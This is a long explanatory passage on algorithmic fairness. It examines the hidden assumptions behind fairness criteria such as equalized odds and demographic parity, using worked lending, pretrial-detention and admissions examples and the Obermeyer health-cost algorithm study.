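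Some critics doubt that even a careful report of this kind would be very useful. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that assessing harm requires examining the organization that uses the algorithm. For example, equal true positive rates in a lender's algorithm don't show how much interest borrowers pay or whether their loans leave them better off.

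## Assumptions made when a decision is turned into a prediction

An equal error rate, like any other statistic about a model, describes a prediction problem that somebody set up by choosing what to predict, about whom, and from which records. Mitchell and colleagues catalogue these choices and the assumptions behind them, using pretrial detention in the United States as a running example. A judge has to decide whether an arrested person can go home until the case is over. A risk assessment tool turns this decision into a prediction of whether the person, if released, would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. An auditor who checks the predictions against a fairness criterion normally takes the set-up for granted, and so misses any unfairness in it.

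### Goal, population and available actions

A court may want to keep people out of jail before trial and also protect the public. If it uses a risk tool, it assumes that better predictions of one or two recorded outcomes will serve those aims. A judge might also consider whether a defendant looks after a relative or would suffer badly in jail. Researchers call the neglect of such considerations "omitted payoff bias". The tool also predicts only what would happen after release, because its developers assume that a detained defendant would commit no crime.

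A tool can satisfy a fairness criterion even when it predicts the wrong outcome for the decision. Suppose a county wants to prevent violence but trains its tool to predict any new arrest, including arrests for drug possession. The tool will label some harmless people high risk. If the court releases them and the police later arrest them for possession, the predictions count as correct. The tool could satisfy equalized odds exactly while the court detains people who are no danger to anyone.

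The population is everyone the police have arrested. As with the entrance exam held on a religious holiday, comparing groups only within this population assumes that people entered it fairly, although the police may have targeted a racial minority. Bad policing can even lower a group's false positive rate. Suppose 100 arrested people from one group would not reoffend, and the tool rates 40 of them high risk, a false positive rate of 40%. The police then begin arresting members of the group for trivial conduct, which adds another 100 people who would not reoffend, all of whom the tool rates low risk. The false positive rate falls to 20%, but the tool still wrongly flags the same 40 people, and another 100 now have an arrest record.

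Researchers also tend to treat release and detention as the judge's only options. Mitchell and colleagues list others that a county could offer, including transport to court, childcare and text reminders of the hearing date. A mother who would miss her hearing because she has no childcare counts as high risk, and a judge who can only release or detain her may detain her. If the county equalizes detention rates across groups, it distributes these needless detentions evenly but doesn't prevent any of them.

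Even the choice of inputs can involve a moral judgment. One pretrial tool has stopped counting missed court dates after a certain period, and American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. Old failures may still help predict new ones, so the case for these rules is that people should eventually get a fresh start. Changing the inputs can also reverse which of two defendants has the higher predicted risk. If both belong to the same group, the group's rates may not change, and a group criterion then gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

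### People whose outcomes nobody observes

In the loan example, the lender learned who would repay by giving everyone a loan, which few lenders would do. Once this lender starts using its model, it will learn the outcomes of only the 56 people it approves in A and the 44 it approves in B. It can still check predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants, but it can't calculate a true positive rate, because it doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

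Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in courts, since people in jail have no chance to be arrested again before trial, and developers usually leave them out of the training data. Developers then have to assume something about the missing outcomes. They may assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded features, which is doubtful if judges respond to unrecorded things, such as a defendant's behavior in the courtroom. Judges may also never have released anyone with certain combinations of features. The developer can then extrapolate from other kinds of defendant, which machine learning models often do badly, or trust the judges and assume that everyone with those features would have committed a crime.

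Trusting past decisions can make a criterion hold automatically. Suppose the lender assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted. Then it counts only approved people as repayers, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups and equal opportunity is guaranteed. The false positive rates are 15% in A (8 of 52) and 18% in B (12 of 68), so the model also looks close to satisfying equalized odds. But the trial showed that the model would refuse 12 repayers in A and 8 in B, and an audit built on this assumption would count them all as defaulters.

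### Measuring the outcome

Observed outcomes can also be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates a construct from the recorded quantity standing in for it. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. Treating a proxy as if it were the construct requires assumptions about the error:

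measured value = true value + error

If measurement errors average zero and are unrelated to group membership, they cancel out over many measurements, but errors often don't meet these conditions. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles wouldn't remove this error, and comparing the averages would exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

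Statisticians call an error that is larger for some groups differential measurement error. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of credit records that cover only formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically used informal lending more, so these records may understate how reliably their members repay. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research on arrests in Seattle. Because of where the city concentrated its police, Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did the same.

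Suppose that 40% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a new crime, but the police catch three-quarters of the offenders in the group they watch closely and half in the other. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool that predicts arrest well will give higher scores to the closely watched group, and it will pass a fairness check that tests calibration against arrests.

The lender's records could have a similar problem. Suppose ten people in B repaid their loans through an agent who failed to report the payments, so the lender recorded them as defaulters. Suppose also that the model would have refused all ten.

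| | Group A | Group B as recorded | Group B in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers among 100 applicants | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Share of refused applicants who repay | 27.3% | 14.3% | 32.1% |

B really has 50 repayers, of whom the model would approve 32, and 50 defaulters, of whom it would approve 12. Equalized odds fails by 16 percentage points on one rate and 4 on the other, although the recorded data showed no gap. In the records, good borrowers made up a smaller share of refused applicants in B than in A, but their true share was larger.

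The approval rate and the repayment rate among approved applicants stay the same only because the model would have refused all ten. If the ten had instead been among the 12 recorded defaulters whom the model would approve, B's actual true positive rate would be 84% and its actual false positive rate 4%, both better than A's. To correct the audit, the lender therefore needs to know which records are wrong as well as how many.

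Usually nobody has the true values to compare with the records. Jacobs and Wallach therefore recommend testing a measure indirectly. One test is whether it gives stable results when the construct has not changed. They mention a respected New York City teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A stable measure may still measure the wrong thing, so they also describe seven aspects of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct:

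- Face validity is whether the results look plausible. COMPAS scores probably do, since the tool draws on theories from criminology.
- Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. As a measure of crime, arrests leave out offences that never lead to an arrest and include false arrests.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. COMPAS would probably agree with other tools trained on arrests, which is little comfort if they share the same fault.
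- Discriminant validity is the absence of unexpected links to other things. If arrests follow police patrols more closely than they follow crime, they lack it.
- Predictive validity is the ability to predict related facts that are not part of the measure. A good measure of medical need should predict how ill patients turn out to be.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the measure supports well-founded beliefs about the construct, for example that people of lower socioeconomic status tend to be in worse health.
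- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. Some teachers whose jobs depended on their students' test scores began to teach to the test.

Consequential validity stretches the ordinary idea of measurement, since misusing a thermometer does not make it less accurate. However, the other six kinds of validity give an auditor plenty to check before calculating any fairness criterion. Even if a measurement passes all of these checks, the facts it records could still be the result of injustice, and whether they are depends on why the groups differ.

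### Health costs as a measure of health needs

The best-known example of a poorly chosen target variable comes from American health care. Health systems run programs that give patients with complex conditions extra appointments and attention from nurses. The programs are expensive, so algorithms help select the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm, with unusually good access to its inputs, its outputs and what later happened to the patients.

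The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, and it did not use race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for review. The researchers compared the scores with patients' actual costs and health.

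The algorithm looked fair when cost was the outcome, because its scores were roughly calibrated for both races. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the scores were far from calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

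These results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer ones may have had trouble getting transport or time off work, and some Black patients may have distrusted the health system or received worse treatment from doctors. Whatever the cause, predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the racial gap in health at a given score.

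To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure works better as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted. A second experiment better indicates what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and compared the top 3% of patients under each.

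| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of the three outcomes, and each model did reasonably well at predicting the other two. Yet the choice of outcome almost doubled the number of Black patients selected. Doctors' judgment made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

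After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint on the model.

Chronic conditions are also only a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the study could have understated the need of Black patients. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings make it unlikely that the gap comes only from how doctors record diagnoses. But every version of the algorithm also relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the program, and changing the target from cost to illness doesn't test that assumption.

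Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which is synthetic to protect patients' privacy, to study what to do when the flawed proxy, cost, is the only outcome available for training. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 variables and another from the 128 that remained after removing demographic details and past spending. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

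This goes against the usual advice to give a model all the information available. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer crimes there to build up the same record. Adding the neighbourhood improves predictions of arrest and can worsen predictions of crime. More formally, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z the extra input. If the prediction depends on Z linearly, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error on Y whenever

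E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs

That is, among people with the same X, those with a higher Z tend to have a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. A developer can calculate Z's covariance with the proxy, but usually has to infer its covariance with the true outcome from an assumption about how people end up in the records.

Another follow-up, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, applies a diagnostic method to a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. It reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes, which suggests that a small early check could have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional checks would have missed it, because a standard validity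 test would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true, but use of care is the wrong construct to test. Jacobs and Wallach test cost as a measure of need, and by that standard it fails on both discriminant and predictive validity. Validity testing works here only if someone first states that the program is about need.

### Adding up individual decisions

Even with good records, developers have to decide how to combine individual results into an overall judgment of the model. The usual approach is to count correct and incorrect decisions, which, according to Mitchell and colleagues, assumes that decisions can be judged separately, symmetrically and simultaneously.

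Judging decisions separately means assuming that a decision about one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. This assumption fails when a bank refuses a loan to one member of a family and that makes it harder for another member to repay theirs. If the second borrower defaults, the bank's records will show the default but not that the refusal contributed to it. Similarly, detaining a parent could affect whether an older child gets into trouble.

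Judging decisions symmetrically means giving every mistake of the same kind the same weight, but a person who can't borrow for a degree usually loses more than one who can't borrow the same amount for a holiday home. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would have repaid in each of two groups. Those it wrongly refuses in the first group mostly wanted to study, while those in the second mostly wanted holiday homes. The lender satisfies equal opportunity because the two rates are equal, although its mistakes do much more harm in the first group.

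Judging decisions simultaneously means treating them as one batch and ignoring how people react over time. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has shown that decisions based on prediction can backfire if people change their behaviour in response. Suppose the police shift their searches towards a group with a higher crime rate. If its members hardly react, they might commit ten fewer crimes, while the other group, now searched less, commits thirty more. There would then be twenty more crimes overall, even though the prediction that led to the shift was accurate.

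These assumptions also support a popular view of fair decision rules. If they hold, and the scores are close to the true probabilities, the best policy is to apply one threshold to everybody, set by how harmful each kind of mistake is, as in Long's detention example. That threshold is also the best one within each group. Some researchers conclude that the rule is fair because it treats people with the same score alike. Under the same conditions, any criterion that requires different thresholds will make the results worse by the decision maker's own standard, which is the strongest basis for the common belief that fairness reduces accuracy.

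### The supposed trade-off between accuracy and fairness

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, finds that the belief in a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy appears in guidance from Google, in a research program of the US defence agency DARPA, and in work by computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers. This belief makes fairness look like a sacrifice and accuracy like a neutral standard. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that machine learning researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave moral ones like this unstated. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, add that researchers who study the tradeoff assume that the two aims inherently conflict and that mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.

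Their central point is that "accuracy" here means agreement with recorded labels, which may be the product of past unfairness. For example, 80 of the model's 100 decisions in B match the lender's mistaken records. If the lender then approves the ten people it wrongly recorded as defaulters, measured accuracy in B falls from 80% to 70%, while true accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. A developer looking only at the records would report this improvement as a loss of accuracy caused by making the model fairer.

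Cofone goes further and argues that there can be no general trade-off, because the recorded outcome is always a stand-in for what the decision maker cares about. A company that wants good employees may train its model on past hires, in which case a more accurate model more closely reproduces the decisions of whoever did the hiring. Cofone also draws on research into model multiplicity, the finding that developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. If so, a developer may be able to reduce a disparity with almost no loss of accuracy by comparing more than one model.

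Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that meeting equalized odds or predictive parity doesn't reduce accuracy, because both compare error rates of some kind. But a developer can also equalize error rates by making the model worse for one group, for example by raising white defendants' scores until COMPAS's false positive rates are equal.

The best reply to the critics is that they have shown that accuracy on the records can differ from accuracy on the truth, but not that meeting a fairness criterion brings a model closer to the truth. Equalized odds already holds in the lender's mistaken records, so enforcing it would change nothing for the ten repayers. Demographic parity would require 12 more approvals in B. If the model can't tell the 56 refused applicants apart and the lender picks 12 of them at random, about four will be true repayers and eight true defaulters, and true accuracy will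 fall from 70% to about 66%. The lender needs to correct its records. The manufacturer of the health algorithm similarly reduced the bias by changing the target variable.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be real when the target is well measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if a proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra information that improves predictions of the proxy will in general also improve predictions of the true outcome. Reducing accuracy then means making more mistakes about real people. A bank's records of its own loans are probably closer to this case than police records of crime. Cofone also accepts that a trade-off may exist in particular situations. Anyone who says that fairness reduces accuracy should therefore explain why the recorded outcome can be trusted. To deny the trade-off, someone should identify the error in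 the records and explain why the proposed criterion would correct it.

Dutta and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because the recorded features reflect people's real qualities less clearly in disadvantaged groups. They recommend collecting more features for the disadvantaged group, which would improve predictions for its members and leave everyone else's unchanged. Cooper replies that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that American authorities have a long history of watching minorities, from Japanese Americans during the Second World War to Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under this proposal, members of the disadvantaged group would have to give up more of their privacy to get decisions as good as everyone else's, while the privileged group would give up nothing. Cooper thinks this would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending but might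 be more tolerable in health care.

The objection is a serious one, but refusing to collect the data also does harm, and it may harm the same people. The ten repayers in B would probably rather show the lender a receipt than go without a loan. Cooper suggests that researchers treat surveillance as a harm to limit and ask whether a few well-chosen features would be enough. How much data is needed also depends on its use. Scoring everyone with extra features means collecting them from every applicant, whereas the check on the health cost label needed records from only 1,024 patients of both races.

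## Assumptions about why groups differ

In the loan example, 60% of group A repaid and 40% of group B did. The lender may have recorded B's payments wrongly, employers may have underpaid B's members and left them less money to repay with, or B's members may have borrowed more than they should have. The repayment records would look the same in every case, so anyone who uses them to choose a fairness criterion relies on a belief about what caused the gap. Friedler and colleagues set out to show mathematically which beliefs support which criteria.

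### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Their scheme describes a decision with three spaces. Each space is a set of descriptions of people, with a measure of how much any two people differ. Construct space holds the qualities that should ideally determine the decision, observed space holds what is recorded about them, and decision space holds the results.

Suppose a college admissions office wants applicants with potential, which it takes to include grit, meaning passion and perseverance in pursuit of a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the office uses a questionnaire. An applicant's grit belongs to construct space, the questionnaire score to observed space, and the offer or rejection to decision space. Friedler and colleagues similarly pair intelligence with IQ, knowledge of a job with years of experience, and propensity to commit crime with a family history of crime.

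An algorithm works only from the records, so any claim about how its decisions relate to people's real qualities requires an assumption about how those qualities were recorded.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that distances between people in observed space nearly match those in construct space. In admissions, it means that some combination of test scores and school grades accurately reflects differences in applicants' real ability to succeed.

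Structural bias means that the recording process distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. For example, research on the SAT, an American admissions test, found that some verbal questions work differently for African American students. Finding structural bias doesn't settle whether the groups really differ, since a biased test can also exaggerate a real difference.

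"We're all equal" is an assumption about construct space only. Under this assumption, individuals differ, but each group has nearly the same spread of the relevant qualities. People who suspect structural bias often add it because they have no other way of knowing what unbiased records would look like.

The assumption that groups are equal can be read as factual or moral. On the factual reading, the groups really are equal. On the moral reading, they may differ, but the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school, so the decision maker should treat them as equal. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the two require different evidence. If a better exam still showed a gap, that would count against the factual reading but not the moral one, which is a view about responsibility.

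*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) gives a lending example of the moral reading. A society may decide that individuals are not responsible for the gender pay gap, and that lenders should therefore adjust applicants' incomes to remove it. Everyone involved knows the adjusted income is fictitious. But a woman who gets a loan based on it must repay the loan from her actual income, so a lender who adopts the moral reading also needs some reason to think the loan will benefit her.

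### The theorems

The 2016 paper gives the words "fairness" and "non-discrimination" narrow technical meanings. A process is fair if people who are close together in construct space get decisions that are close together:

if distance(x, y) ≤ ε in construct space, then distance(decision for x, decision for y) ≤ ε′

This definition doesn't limit how a system treats very different people relative to each other. A college could give its highest ratings to its weakest applicants and its lowest to its strongest and still meet the definition, as long as similar applicants got similar ratings.

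Non-discrimination concerns groups. The paper defines group skew as the distortion of distances between groups divided by the average distortion within them. A process is non-discriminatory if it produces little group skew between construct space and decision space. A process can fail either definition without being unfair or discriminatory in the everyday sense.

According to Theorem 4.1, fairness is attainable if what you see is what you get, meaning that the records closely reflect real ability. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.05 in real ability. If the records change the difference between any two applicants by at most 0.01, these two differ by at most 0.06 in the records. If the system then changes differences by at most 0.02, their ratings differ by at most 0.08. The errors only add up, so applicants of similar ability get similar ratings if the records are accurate and the system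 treats similar records similarly.

Theorem 4.2 greatly limits this result. If the only possible decisions are yes and no, no system that uses both can be fair, even with accurate records. At least two nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and get decisions that are as different as possible. The proof requires applicants close to the cut-off on both sides. If everyone scored below 40 or above 60, a cut-off of 50 would not separate any nearly identical applicants. But large applicant pools seldom have such gaps, so Theorem 4.1's fairness guarantee mostly covers people's scores and not the admissions, loans or jobs that depend on them.

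A college could avoid treating similar applicants very differently at the cutoff by deciding at random near it, as Dwork and colleagues' definition allows. One applicant might have a 49% chance of admission and the next 51%. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* points out that two identical applicants can then get different decisions, although people generally expect a decision maker to have a reason for treating them differently.

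Theorem 4.3 is that equal group outcomes guarantee non-discrimination if we're all equal. If the groups are at most ε apart in construct space and at most ε′ apart in the decisions, then

group skew ≤ max(ε, ε′) / δ

where δ is a small amount of noise that the definition adds to avoid dividing by zero. The proof needs no assumption about the records, which is why the result appeals to people who distrust them. For the same reason, it promises little about individuals. A college that ignored every application and held a lottery with equal odds for each group would qualify.

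Each method fails if the other assumption is true. Suppose two groups have average abilities of 70 and 60, the exam measures ability accurately, and the college must admit half of each group. If scores are spread evenly around the averages, the cut-offs will be 70 and 60. The college will reject an applicant with 68 from the first group and admit one with 62 from the second. Requiring equal group outcomes has produced unfairness in the paper's sense, and also discrimination against the group with the higher average ability.

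Now suppose both groups have an average real ability of 70, but the exam takes ten points off everyone in the second. A college that treats equal scores equally, with a cut-off of 70, admits half of the first group but only those in the second whose real ability is 80 or more. Applying the same cut-off to biased scores carries the bias into the admissions decisions. If the groups do differ in ability but the exam exaggerates the gap, a single cut-off corrects too little and equal admission rates correct too much.

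In 2021 the same researchers published a revised version with four spaces, because outcomes have constructs and records too. First-year grades, for instance, are a record of the construct "success in college". An analyst can now trust a system's inputs while distrusting the outcomes used to train it, or the reverse. The change also clarifies where equalized odds belongs. Like demographic parity, it compares groups, but it relies on recorded outcomes and so fits the "what you see is what you get" assumption. The revised version also argues more firmly that taking data from criminal justice and education at face value is unreasonable, because so much research has found structural bias in those fields.

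### Two answers for the lender

The lender's model meets equalized odds but would have to approve 12 more people in group B to reach demographic parity. Suppose that, according to the records, two of the next 12 in line repaid and ten defaulted.

If the records are right, those ten are bad loans. But suppose the groups are really equal, and the lender wrongly recorded 20 of B's repayers as defaulters. Suppose also that the model would have approved six of the 20 and refused the other 14, eight of whom are among the next 12 in line.

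| | Group A | Group B if the records are right | Group B if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers among 100 applicants | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| True positive rate now | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate now | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| True positive rate after 12 more approvals | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| False positive rate after 12 more approvals | 20% | 37% | 20% |

If the records are right, the lender should keep equalized odds, since demographic parity would mean approving 37% of B's defaulters but only 20% of A's. If the groups actually repay at the same rate, the model only appeared to meet equalized odds. It was refusing 22 of B's 60 real repayers but only 12 of A's, and the extra approvals under demographic parity give B the same rates as A. The lender would see the same records in both cases, so it couldn't tell from them which case was true.

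Yeom and Tschantz (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. Their premise is that a model should not produce a larger gap between groups than really exists, a fault they call disparity amplification. They say an assumption about the data supports a criterion if every model that meets the criterion avoids this fault and every perfect model meets the criterion. "We're all equal" supports demographic parity because, if the groups do not really differ, any gap in approvals is larger than the real one. "What you see is what you get" supports equalized odds because equal error rates keep the gap in approvals from exceeding the gap in repayment (12 points against 20 in the example).

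When the groups really differ, even the best possible model that satisfies demographic parity can have an accuracy, averaged over the two groups, of at most 1 minus half the real gap. With a real gap of 20 percentage points, the limit is 90%. This limit matters little to this lender, whose model is right 80% of the time. If the records are right, the 12 extra approvals would reduce its accuracy to 76%.

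Predictive parity does badly on this test whatever one assumes. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a lender could approve 95% of A and 5% of B and still satisfy predictive parity, as long as about 61% of those approved and 39% of those refused in each group would repay. Yeom and Tschantz take this as a reason to prefer equalized odds, but their argument depends on starting with gaps in approval rates. Someone who starts, as Northpointe did, from the idea that a decision should be equally reliable for every group would choose a different criterion, even with the same belief about the data.

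### Positions in between

Few people would say that records are perfectly accurate or that groups are exactly equal. Yeom and Tschantz therefore let α stand for the share of the recorded gap that is real. "We're all equal" corresponds to α = 0, and accurate records imply α = 1. The matching test is

gap in approval rates ≤ α × gap in recorded outcomes

For the lender, this is 12 ≤ α × 20, so the model passes only if at least 60% of the recorded gap is real. In the earlier case of the ten borrowers whose agent failed to report their payments, the true repayment rates were 60% and 50%. Half the recorded gap was real, so the model fails, but by only two points. Demographic parity would have been too strict because it allows no gap.

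The test needs a value for α, which the lender's records don't contain. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* makes the general point that data alone cannot show what caused a recorded inequality. Evidence has to come from outside the records, such as from borrowers' receipts or a study of how the lender handles late payments. Yeom and Tschantz suggest setting α through social research and public dialogue. Research is the right method for finding out how much of the gap is an error. Public dialogue makes more sense on the moral reading, where the question is how much of a real gap should count against B's applicants.

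### Unequal lives

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that construct space does not separate the abilities people have now from the potential they were born with. They add a potential space before it. What they call life's bias acts between potential and ability, and covers schools, family income, connections and everything else that helps or hinders a person's development. Measurement bias acts between ability and the records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still uses this extended scheme.

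This lending example comes from the philosopher Reuben Binns. Suppose records show that women repay less often than men. Lenders may have given men more leeway over late payments, so the records make equally reliable borrowers look different. Or women may more often be single parents and so find repayment harder, in which case the records are accurate and the difference comes from life's bias. Someone could believe that women and men have equal potential and still accept that they now differ in ability to repay.

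Hertweck and colleagues read the original scheme as supporting demographic parity if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are equal in present ability. The moral reason they find for this rule is that people should not be made worse off by things they aren't responsible for, and nobody is responsible for a lender's mistakes about them. Nobody chooses the family or neighbourhood they are born into either, so the natural extension is that demographic parity is right if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

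The word "unjust" matters because theories of justice disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Luck egalitarians would count every unchosen disadvantage as unjust, whereas the philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that social class had not shaped them and they benefited the worst off. Others see nothing unjust in the advantage some children get from bedtime stories, even if reading to children is more common in some cultures than others. Luck egalitarians have a good reply to anyone who attributes a group difference to free choice. If two groups start with equal potential and one consistently makes worse choices, something probably caused the difference, and its members are unlikely to be responsible for it.

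The extended rule has a gap where both biases are present. Suppose two groups have equal potential, free choices have led to real repayment rates of 60% and 50%, and recording errors have lowered the second figure to 40%. The rule calls for demographic parity because of the measurement bias. Yet correcting the errors would still leave a ten-point difference that did not result from anyone wronging anyone else.

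Hertweck and colleagues themselves reject the rule because of two counterexamples. In the first, every child has the same innate risk of a severe disease, but discrimination has kept one group of mothers poor and living near factories whose pollution raises the risk. A treatment before birth prevents the disease but causes monthly migraines. A perfect test identifies the children who need it, say 30 in 1,000 in the poor group and 10 in 1,000 in the other. The example has both equal potential and unjust life's bias, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. Doctors could comply only by withholding treatment from children who would get the disease or by treating children who wouldn't and causing them migraines, and neither would benefit any child.

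They argue that a place at a university that is too demanding can harm a student, just as a treatment harms people who don't need it. A loan can also harm someone who will default, so a lender can't dismiss the treatment example as unusual.

The second counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. A drone saves more lives in a crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximizes rescues gives people in the suburbs about a tenth of city residents' chance of being rescued. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, only because people have a mild, innocent preference for living near members of their own group. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal rescue rates between the groups, although nobody has suffered an injustice. They concede that this case is less clear-cut and that it would be best to balance equality against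 the number of lives saved. It is also doubtful that group membership matters here, since a member of the mostly suburban group who lives in the city has the same chance as the neighbours, and everyone in the suburbs seems to have the same complaint.

Despite these cases, the distinction between the two biases remains valid and useful to the lender. If measurement bias causes the gap, the lender can correct its records. If life's bias causes it, the records are accurate, and some of the people the lender approves to reach demographic parity will default. The lender then has to decide whether those who default are better off for having had the loan.

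### When to level the playing field

Theorists of equal opportunity have long asked how far back to look for unfair causes. Roemer (2002), an economist and political philosopher, describes the popular ideal as leveling the playing field, after which individuals are on their own and outcomes reflect their effort. People who share this ideal can still disagree about when individuals become responsible for their outcomes. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 155*, Roemer believes that an unbiased selection can be deeply unjust if it follows radically unequal schooling.

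Friedler and colleagues use this idea to choose between their assumptions. If the decision comes at a stage of life when society should still be equalizing opportunities, the assumption should be "we're all equal". If it comes when only people's own efforts should count, "what you see is what you get" may be right. They describe three college admissions policies. A college may want applicants with high current achievement, and must then decide whether its exams measure that accurately. It may want applicants with high innate potential, which makes the relevant qualities those they had at birth. Or it may see admissions as a social equalizer and aim to admit different social classes at about the same rate, which commits it to treating them as equal.

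Someone who holds that society should equalize people's chances by the time they leave school, and that a borrower of 40 should answer for their own record, needs to know whether those chances were in fact equalized. If group B's schools were poor, a borrower from group B entered adulthood without the help that was supposed to make it fair to judge them on their record. Choosing an age at which people become responsible for their records is therefore not enough without evidence about what happened to them before that age.

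Groups defined by race or sex can also combine people with very different circumstances. Roemer, in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, instead sorts people into types whose members have roughly equal circumstances, and then holds individuals responsible for their effort. Demographic parity between races does not distinguish between Black applicants from rich and poor families, so a lender could satisfy it by approving mainly the rich applicants in each group.

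### Bias within a group

The assumptions so far concern differences between groups. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, look for assumptions about what bias does inside each group. They imagine a fair world without prejudice, in which each person has some probability of the outcome, and a biasing process that turns these fair probabilities into the ones found in real data. They identify five assumptions that researchers often make without saying so:

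- "No harm, no foul": within one group, a decision rule that fits the data better is also better by the standards of the fair world.
- "Fairness as optimization": within one group, any improvement by the standards of the fair world will also show up as a better fit to the data.
- "Representation matters": a rule that fits the data for some group less well than it could cannot be unbiased.
- "Affirmative action": a developer can reach an unbiased rule by setting a different threshold for each group.
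- "Double standard": the rule that best fits the biased data amounts, in the fair world, to holding each group to a different standard.

They prove that "no harm, no foul" and "representation matters" each imply "affirmative action", and that "fairness as optimization" implies "double standard". For yes-or-no outcomes, leaving aside probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, "affirmative action" holds if and only if, for any two people x and x′ in the same group,

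fair probability of x ≤ fair probability of x′ implies recorded probability of x ≤ recorded probability of x′

"Double standard" is equivalent to the same condition in the other direction. The condition allows bias to push a whole group down, but not to put a weaker member of the group ahead of a stronger one.

For example, suppose Ann and Bea belong to the same group. Ann's fair probability of repaying is 70% and Bea's is 60%, but the recorded probabilities are 40% for Ann and 50% for Bea. A fair rule with a threshold of 65% would approve Ann and refuse Bea. No threshold on the recorded probabilities can do this, because any threshold low enough to approve Ann also approves Bea.

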